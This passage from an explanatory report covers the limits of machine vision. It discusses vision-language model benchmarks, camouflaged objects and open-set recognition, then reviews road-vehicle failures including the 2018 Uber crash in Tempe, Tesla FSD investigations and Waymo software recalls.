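GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, especially at tracing lines and recognizing contours. General conclusions about VLMs based on the near-zero scores of 2025 would therefore be out of date, although Su and colleagues used different images. The gap with people also remained large, since a model missed a question only if it failed three times at something three people had all answered correctly.

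These percentages don't measure how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. The researchers removed easy questions, and their annotators could enlarge the images. The researchers also gave some models resized images and others the originals, so small differences between the models' scores may be due to resizing.

In an earlier round of the same study, four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, made errors that suggest what still goes wrong. When an image hid a panda in zigzag stripes, they answered "cat", "tiger" or "fox" on every attempt. Another image had a speech bubble containing the misspelled word "cirto", which all four models read as "grito", Spanish for "shout". Preferring a likely word to the actual letters would have helped with EZ-Gimpy, which used dictionary words, but here it produced a wrong answer.

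### Answering without the object

High scores on photographs may also overstate how well a model finds objects. Lan and colleagues tested seven openly available models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is present in a photograph. The models scored 94% to 98% with the original images and 50% to 57%, close to chance, with no image, so they did use the pictures.

The models needed surprisingly little of each picture. Deleting a random three-quarters of the image tokens lowered two of the models' scores by only about three percentage points. This may be partly because the encoder had already spread information from each patch to the others. But even when the researchers blacked out three-quarters of the image itself, the models scored 76% to 81%.

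The researchers then removed the object each question was about. Qwen3-VL-32B had answered "yes" to 96% of questions about objects that were present. It still answered "yes" to 90% after they blacked out the object's pixels, and to 74% after they blacked out the whole box around it. Blacking out an object's pixels leaves its outline, so some of these answers are reasonable. "Yes" answers are harder to defend for a further set of images, in which image-editing software had replaced the object with something unrelated. Six models still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of those questions.

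The rest of the scene probably suggested the answer, as a baseball field suggests a glove. This is the same kind of shortcut as recognizing cows by the grass around them, so a good POPE score is weak evidence that a model would notice an out-of-place object or the absence of an expected one.

### Robots at a crowded table

Clutter has more direct consequences when a model controls a machine. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers usually build one by further training a VLM on recorded demonstrations.

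In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) trained four vision-language-action models to put groceries in a bin. The 2,000 demonstrations covered eight products, but each showed only one product on an otherwise clear table. With one product on the table, all four models succeeded at least 80% of the time. Success fell below 10% as the researchers added up to seven other products. Each result came from 100 runs on a real robot arm.

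The models probably learned in training to grasp whatever was on the table. That would have matched every demonstration without using the name in the instruction, but it does not work when there are several objects to choose from. Three of the models did often grasp the only object present when the instruction named a different one.

The researchers also changed the background behind a single product, with 50 runs for each model and condition. They put a patterned cloth on the table, replaced the backdrop, scattered colored papers over the table, or combined the new cloth with the new backdrop. Replacing the backdrop alone reduced success slightly in three models and sharply in the fourth, Pi-0.5. Colored papers typically reduced success by 10 to 15 percentage points, though Pi-0.5 fell almost to zero, and the cloth reduced it by a further 5 to 15 points. Changes next to the object therefore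 reduced success more than changes farther away. The collapse of Pi-0.5 is clear, but the smaller differences are uncertain because a success rate of 50% over 50 runs has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Vo and colleagues' remedy separates finding the object from moving the arm. A segmentation network outlines and numbers everything on the table. A VLM, Qwen3-VL, picks the numbers that match the instruction, and the program blacks out the rest. It then replaces the remaining colors with estimated depth, so the pattern of a tablecloth can't influence the movement. With these filtered images, the same type of robot model succeeded about 80% of the time when the target was among seven other products, and at least 80% of the time on every changed background.

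Filtering accounted for most of the improvement. In one comparison using cluttered scenes, Pi-0 succeeded 5% of the time with ordinary images and 71% of the time with a simple version of the filter that kept the colors. The system took longer to act and still had trouble when products stood so close together that the segmentation network merged them. But a VLM could identify a named bottle among other groceries once another network had supplied the outlines.

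### What failure on camouflage predicts

*HueManity* (2025), which presents 83,850 images of characters made of colored dots, calls reading them "a direct proxy" for handling real-world visual challenges. Researchers made a similar claim about CAPTCHAs in 2003, but they expected success at reading characters to show progress, whereas *HueManity* treats failure as evidence of a weakness.

There is little evidence that scores on hidden figures directly predict how well a model sees ordinary scenes. None of these studies tested whether the models that find more camouflaged figures also make fewer mistakes in ordinary scenes. The Turing Eye Test could not have shown this in 2025, because nearly every model scored zero and so could not be ranked. Absolute scores are also a poor guide to ordinary vision. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 94% on POPE, while its successor LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 8.1% on ChromouVQA.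 Some of POPE's answers are predictable from context, but that doesn't explain such a large difference. Training an encoder on hidden figures can also raise its score from zero to about 90% without helping it with figures in another style, so a higher score need not mean better vision.

The robots' failures in real clutter don't support the prediction either, because the bottles were in plain view and the models had learned from demonstrations that never required them to choose between objects. A VLM solved much of the problem by selecting the right object, even though models of the same family do badly on dot patterns.

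Failure on camouflage is in one respect better evidence than success on characters, because failing a narrow test can show that a particular ability is missing or unreliable. The dot patterns remove almost every cue except color, and the moving figures leave only motion. But ordinary objects usually also have an outline, shading, texture and a familiar setting, so a model that can't use color or motion alone may never need to.

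The weakness is most likely to matter when the other cues are also missing, as when a person in a dark coat stands in front of a dark shopfront at dusk, or behind railings that break up their outline. Camouflage tests are therefore no better than character tests at predicting how often a system will fail in the real world, but they can help researchers choose which photographs to test it on.

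## Objects outside the list of known classes

A recognition system can fail on an object in plain view if its training did not include that kind of object. Character tests avoid this problem because every puzzle uses the same few dozen characters. On a road, a system may encounter things it was not trained on, such as a mattress that has fallen off a truck, a horse that has escaped from a field, or a person crossing the street in a carnival costume.

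### Why an unknown object still gets a name

Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which converts the network's score for each class into a probability. If *z*ᵢ is the score for class *i* and there are *K* known classes, then

P(class *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*_K)]

The probabilities always add up to 1, so none is left for "none of these". Suppose a program knows only cars, pedestrians and bicycles, and its camera shows a mattress on the road. The table gives the result for three possible sets of scores.

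| Scores (car, pedestrian, bicycle) | Car | Pedestrian | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| −3.0, −4.0, −4.5 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

The program labels the mattress a car every time. Lowering all the scores by 5 doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A mattress that looks very little like any of the three classes can therefore get the same probabilities as one that looks somewhat like a car. Doubling the scores makes the program assign a higher probability to the same wrong label.

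A network can be given a class called "other", but it then needs training examples of all the objects outside the list. Chellapilla and Simard had the same difficulty in character segmentation, where invalid patterns were too numerous to sample. Boult argues in *Learning and the Unknown* that neither a catch-all class nor a rule for rejecting uncertain answers is enough, because the system's answer for an unknown object may not appear uncertain.

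### Recognition with "unknown" as an answer

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, in which some test objects belong to classes that were absent from training. The program must reject these objects as unknown and name the ones from known classes. The paper gives the example of a biologist interested in a single species of fish, who needs a program that also rejects anything else that might appear in the water.

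They measured how incomplete a list of classes is with a quantity called openness:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)]

The target classes are those the program has to identify. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street photographs, has 19 standard classes. If a program trains on all 19, must identify all 19 and is tested on no others, openness is 1 − √(38/38), or 0%. If the test contains 57 classes, including the original 19, openness is 29%. If it contains 1,000, openness is 81%. The formula depends only on the number of classes, not on how much they look alike, so it doesn't measure how hard the unknown objects are to reject.

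Scheirer and colleagues also explained why ordinary training handles unknown objects badly. A classifier that has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds may do so with a flat boundary, treating everything on one side as a dog. That side includes regions far from any dog in the training data. A raccoon that falls there becomes a "dog", because no training example gave the classifier a reason to exclude it. The researchers called this danger open space risk and proposed measuring it as

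open space risk = size of the "dog" region far from known dogs / size of the entire "dog" region

Their training method minimizes open space risk plus a weighted measure of errors on the training data. Both terms are necessary because a program can eliminate open space risk by never answering "dog", and can avoid missing any dogs by answering "dog" to everything, including raccoons. Their classifier adds a second flat boundary on the far side of the dogs, so only the space between the two boundaries counts as "dog". They presented it as a step toward a solution, since that space can still extend far from any known dog.

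### Ways to flag the unknown

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. If the program must be at least 90% confident before naming an object, it rejects the mattress under all three sets of scores in the table. But it also rejects a real pedestrian whom it recognizes with 85% confidence, and it accepts an unknown object that scores 95%.

*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* illustrates the drawback of a fixed confidence threshold with a program trained to recognize birds and cats but not vehicles or tigers. A tiger looks much more like a cat than a vehicle does, so the program will probably classify it with more confidence. A threshold that rejects the vehicle may therefore accept the tiger, and raising it enough to reject the tiger may also reject some cats.

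Another method measures distance. A network's later layers represent each image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a "feature space". If *x* is the point for a new image and *c*ᵢ is the center of known class *i*, the program flags the image when

the smallest distance from *x* to any *c*ᵢ > a chosen limit

Unlike softmax, this rule can flag a mattress as unknown if it is far from every class, even when the nearest class is "car". Miller (2021), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, trains a network to gather each known class tightly around a fixed point, which leaves more room between classes for unknown objects.

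*Towards Open Set* (Bendale, 2016) replaces softmax with OpenMax, a layer that uses the pattern of activity in the network's next-to-last layer to estimate the probability that an image belongs to no known class. For one "fooling" image, made to get a confident answer without showing the object, softmax gave a score of 1.0, so no confidence threshold could have rejected it. OpenMax gave the same image a score of 0.00.

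Distance helps only if the network's features separate the unknown object from the known ones. Features that distinguish cars from pedestrians may not distinguish a car from a large box, so the box's features may lie close to those of cars. Boult concluded in 2019 that existing techniques were still insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

Open-vocabulary detectors compare each part of an image with class names that a user supplies as text, much as CLIP compares a whole photograph with captions. A user can add "mattress" to the list without retraining the detector, but someone still has to anticipate that class. A general phrase such as "obstacle on the road" covers more objects if the detector associates it with the particular object in view. Even with a correct phrase, a detector can still miss the object, as Grounding DINO did in street scenes.

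Flagging an object as unknown also does not identify it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Open-Set Object Detection and Discovery* that open-set detectors give all unknown objects the same label, so people must sort and name them before the system can learn new classes. Their method automatically groups the unknown objects by appearance. *Revisiting Open World Object Detection* (2022) describes a related approach, open-world learning, in which a system adds new classes over time. These methods can improve the next version of a car's software, but the current version still has to respond to the mattress without knowing what it is.

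### The cost of false alarms

A system that flags unknown objects will sometimes flag ordinary ones. Suppose a car's software examines 1,000 candidate regions of the scene each second and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000:

1,000 regions a second × 1/10,000 × 3,600 seconds = 360 false alarms an hour

The software raises a false alarm every ten seconds, although it judges 99.99% of ordinary regions correctly. If the car meets one real unknown obstacle an hour and detects it, only 1 alarm in 361 is real. To reduce false alarms to one an hour, the error rate would have to fall to 1 in 3.6 million regions.

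A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real obstacles. The software could wait to see whether an alarm persists, which would remove brief errors. But a shadow that looks like an obstacle may keep looking like one, and a car at 45 miles per hour travels 66 feet during each second of waiting. The software can also ignore regions away from the road, or respond to a doubtful alarm by slowing the car slightly instead of braking hard.

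### Testing for unexpected objects on roads

Work on open-set recognition began with whole images, but a car must find unknown objects within a scene. The title of a 2020 paper by Dhamija, Günther and colleagues called open-set conditions "the overlooked elephant of object detection" (cited in *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection*, 2023). As Scheirer and colleagues had noted, detection is naturally an open-set task because a detector looks for a few kinds of object and must reject everything else in the picture.

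Researchers test this ability on road scenes with benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. A program scores every pixel by how likely it is to belong to an unexpected object. Fishyscapes includes Static, which has objects pasted into street photographs, and Lost & Found, which has small, scattered objects on real roads. The unexpected objects in RoadAnomaly21, part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, were in the original photographs and belong to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025).

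The benchmarks commonly report average precision, which reaches 100 if the program ranks every unexpected pixel above every ordinary one. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 95.26 on Fishyscapes Static and 93.12 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Its false-positive rates, the shares of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged, were 0.27% and 0.06%.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a lower score of 69.5 on the Lost & Found validation images, up from 46.0 for the method it built on. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.01 on Lost & Found, which it calls the highest score among the methods it compares. *OoDDINO* had reported a higher score a year earlier, so whether a method leads on these benchmarks depends on which other methods the paper includes.

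The 2026 CLIP method needs no additional training, and adding text prompts for unexpected objects helped it reach its best Lost & Found score. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly test, its average precision was 92.83. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unexpected pixels, it wrongly flagged 2.89% of ordinary ones, or about 58,000 pixels in a two-million-pixel image. Even a rate of 0.06% would be about 1,200 pixels, enough to fill a patch 35 pixels square. Software can probably filter out these pixels if they are scattered, but a cluster of them looks like an obstacle.

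A program can score most pixels correctly and still outline objects poorly, so SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole objects. It compares the overlap between a real object and the predicted region with their combined area. On this measure, Mask2Anomaly, a strong earlier method, scored 60.4 out of 100 on RoadAnomaly21.

The pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static may make it a less useful guide to performance on real roads. The 2026 CLIP paper observes that methods trained with examples of objects outside the known classes dominate Static, and attributes this to its synthetic images. These methods may partly be learning to detect pasting rather than unfamiliar objects. High scores on Lost & Found are better evidence because its objects were really on the road.

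### Learning to report nothing

Benchmarks can also hide false alarms by including a target in every image. This is standard in camouflaged object detection, in which a program must outline an animal or other object that blends into its surroundings. To test what happens when the object is missing, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026), in *CFCamo*, used image-editing software to remove the hidden object from each of 2,352 test photographs and fill the gap with plausible background. A model passed a pair if it drew a box on the original and reported no object in the edited version.

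Seg-R1-7B, an earlier model built for the task, still drew a box on 38% of the edited images from COD10K, the largest of the three test collections. Its prompt allowed it to report that there was no object, but every image it was trained on had contained one, so the correct answer had always included a box.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on pairs of original and edited images. They rewarded the model for an accurate outline and the correct answer format, and gave it another reward that depended on its answers to both images in a pair.

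| Object present | Object removed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a box | Reports nothing | 4 |
| Draws a box | Draws a box | 0 |
| Reports nothing | Reports nothing | 0 |
| Reports nothing | Draws a box | −3 |

A model earns nothing from this reward if it always draws a box or always abstains. The trained model, CFCamo, passed 80.0% to 90.8% of the pairs in the three collections. The next table shows the results on COD10K, including those for a version trained only on the original images.

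| Model | Draws a box when object is present | Reports nothing when object is removed | Passes the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-R1-7B | 81.2% | 62.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 73.9% | 88.7% | 64.6% |
| CFCamo | 92.3% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Trained without edited images | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The version trained without edited images almost always drew a box, even when the image contained no target. The standard COD10K test cannot detect this fault because every image in it contains a target, and on that test this version scored slightly higher than the corresponding version trained on pairs (0.879 against 0.875 on the main measure of outline quality).

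Before applying the paired reward, Li and colleagues trained versions of the model on different proportions of images with and without objects. With three times as many images with objects as without, the model drew a box on 90.4% of the originals in another collection, CAMO, but correctly abstained on only 49.2% of the edited ones. With the proportions reversed, it drew a box on only 16.4% of the originals but abstained on all of the edited ones. Changing the proportions thus improved either detection or abstention and worsened the other, whereas rewarding the two answers together improved both.

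The pair score is lenient because it counts any valid box on the original image, even one in the wrong place. CFCamo was also trained on images edited with the same software as the test images, so it may have learned to recognize traces of editing. Photographs of the same places with and without a real animal would be a stronger test.

### The Tempe crash

A system that can answer "unknown" must also respond well when it does. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between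 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The SUV used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", meaning unknown. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
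|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

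Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions to predict where it would go. With only one position, it usually predicted that the object would stay still. If the classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. None of these predictions showed her crossing into the SUV's path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had tracked her for 4.4 seconds. Regardless of how the software classified her, her positions over that time would have shown her moving toward the SUV's lane.

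The "other" class provided little protection. The software did not assign unknown objects a likely destination, treated them as stationary and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the SUV's path. This would have avoided many needless reactions to objects beside the road, but it was unsafe when an unknown object was moving into the road.

Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either. The software did not include crossing as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from her observed speed, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators considered such crossings a foreseeable risk. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that people occasionally crossed between intersections.

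When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause sudden, unnecessary maneuvers. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. The SUV traveled about 60 feet during that second. By then the collision was unavoidable, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

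The board accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. But it found that preventing emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other.

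The board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than faulty perception. It attributed this failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. According to the board, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

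The board also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and did not supervise its operators effectively. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators.
- Uber lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one.
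- The woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transportation department did not sufficiently oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

The board attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. Better recognition or an attentive operator could have prevented this crash, and Volvo's own braking system might have. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The British organization Thatcham Research reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

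Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's safety systems active. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. But it correctly classified her as a pedestrian from 290 feet away, so the simulation doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough if it had still misclassified her.

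## Vision systems on roads and in clinics

A recognition program in a car or a clinic is part of a larger system, and the system can fail even when the program works. In a car, perception software detects and classifies objects, planning software decides how to drive, and a person may have to watch the road and take over. All three failed in the Tempe crash. Investigations often give enough detail to tell which parts failed.

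### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the driver doesn't respond to a hazard in time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that versions that detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%. The benefit disappears on unlit roads at night, where pedestrians face the highest risk of death.

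Reflective clothing helps human drivers notice pedestrians in the dark. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether it also helps automatic braking. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h (25 mph) toward an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips around the limbs and joints. Such strips help people recognize a walker from the way the limbs move. The researchers also varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level that US highway authorities recommend for crosswalks.

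| Car | Trials | Trials with a collision | Average speed reduction | Response to reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% | Never slowed |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% | Never slowed |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% | Stopped in time in all trials but one |

The Honda did not slow for the running jacket either. Yet under street lighting, both the Honda and the Mazda slowed for the same mannequin in plain black. The failure was probably in perception, because a planning fault should have affected every outfit. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of parts of one person, which would be a failure of figure-ground segregation. This explanation is conjecture because they observed only the braking.

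The study used only three car models and no statistical tests. The Subaru collided only once in 53 trials, but its true failure rate could still be about 9%. The finding that the Honda and Mazda did not respond to the strips is more convincing, because it held at every lighting level.

Testing organizations around the world use mannequins that meet the same specification. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design software too narrowly. A standard mannequin has the same drawback as a CAPTCHA generator, since software can pass the test by relying on features that real pedestrians may lack. Kidd and Spivey recommend that official tests vary the mannequins' clothing.

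The average performance of pedestrian braking systems at night has improved quickly. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by AAA, the American motoring organization, these systems avoided no nighttime collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. In the same research, however, the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Tesla's software in glare and dust

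Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stay attentive and ready to intervene. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when poor visibility has degraded the cameras' performance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this software in October 2024.

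In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The document closing the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

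These perception failures also made supervision harder. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, notes that the drivers may not have known that they needed to intervene or that conditions had impaired FSD. A driver can watch the road even without a warning, but glare that affects the cameras may also affect the driver.

Tesla estimated that an update to its detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the problem with glare. In March the regulator did not yet know which cars had it. In its July letter, the regulator asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", although the title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any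 of these crashes.

NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23, 2026, to answer eight of the agency's questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash that October, reports that the investigation was continuing and covered about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not concluded that FSD has a defect.

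U.S. regulators were less concerned about false alarms. On July 2, 2026, they closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

A crash involving such a system can have causes other than a failure of vision. In a fatal crash in Texas, the driver of a Tesla had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The cause of the October crash that Digital Trends describes is less clear. A Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway, past cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with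 FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, the performance of both its hazard detection and its driver monitoring would need explaining.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can send guidance when a car signals for help. The company has recalled its software several times, usually by sending an update to the whole fleet.

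| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed school buses that were signaling traffic to stop |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entered standing water on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway work zones |

The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) recounts that the recall over gates and chains followed a series of minor crashes. NHTSA closed its investigation of these crashes in July 2025, after the recall. A chain across a driveway is hard for a recognition system to detect because it is thin and most of the image around it shows the open road behind. But the recall alone does not show whether the software missed the barriers or detected them and still judged the way to be clear.

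The school bus evidence points more clearly to planning errors. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars were stopped or stopping for a bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. A car that stops for a bus has probably detected it. In an Atlanta incident NHTSA describes, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

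When Waymo announced the recall, it said its software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, which Texas authorities had asked it to do (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The violations continued, and the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026 (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

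One of these incidents involved a human error. On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" This was the right question, and checking with a person was suitably cautious when the system was uncertain. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives this account from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, which has not yet determined the probable cause.

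In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The two other recalls of 2026 differ in the same way. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains that on flooded roads, a car might detect the water and slow down but fail to stop. Detection worked at least in part, so the fault was in judging the danger or in planning. At the freeway work zones, the cars did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). This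 looks more like a perception failure. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* counts at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

A car can hit a pedestrian even after its vision system has detected her. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. No camera could have detected the child while she was behind the other vehicle, so the main way for the car to protect her was to approach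 slowly. The regulator's investigation covers how the car should behave near schools at drop-off times.

### What the rest of the car adds

A driverless car can be safer than its camera classifier alone would make it, because other parts of the system compensate for some of the classifier's errors. A pedestrian printed on the side of a van may fool a camera, but lidar's distance measurements show that the picture is flat. Lidar can also measure the size and position of a mattress in the road, even if the software can't identify it. Radar measures speed directly, and its radio waves pass through fog and dust better than light does, but it gives much less detail about shape.

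Two sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian only 0.01% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If two systems each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. If half of each system's misses happen in heavy rain that defeats both, that rises to at least 0.5%, or 50 times as often. The software must also combine the signals well. Two of the three SUVs in the IIHS tests had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that performed badly had both.

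A detailed map stores the positions of curbs, crosswalks and traffic signs, so the software can compare the current scene with the map. An object that isn't on the map deserves attention, whatever it is. But a map can be out of date, for example when workers have just closed a ramp. Tracking an object over time provides another check, but Uber's software in Tempe lost that check each time it reclassified the woman.

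The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is supposed to work. Restricting it can remove the cases that the system handles worst. Suppose a car fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians in ordinary weather but in 1 of 100 in heavy snow, and 2% of its encounters happen in snow. About two-thirds of its failures then happen in snow, and keeping the car parked in snow would prevent them without improving its vision. Waymo did this kind of thing when it restricted freeway driving after the work-zone incidents and added weather-related limits after the flood. Such restrictions work only if the car or its operator recognizes the excluded conditions in time, which is the subject of the Tesla investigation.

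Crash records give the best evidence of what the parts achieve together. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo later reported from 170 million miles of driving that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, which is also a reduction of about 92%.

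Waymo's employees did the study, and comparisons of this kind depend on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. Still, reductions this large are hard to explain by errors in those estimates alone. They are strong evidence that a system with imperfect vision can injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads and in the conditions it is designed for. They don't show how much the cameras contributed, or how the cars would perform on roads and in weather that Waymo avoids.

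The choice of comparison can considerably change how safe a driving system appears. Tesla reports 5.1 million to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, seven or eight times the US average of about 699,000, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). The advantage falls to between 2.4 and 2.7 times when the comparison is with Teslas that people drive manually with active safety features, which go about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. A human also supervises FSD, so its figures measure the person and software together.

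### Ink marks, hospitals and X-rays

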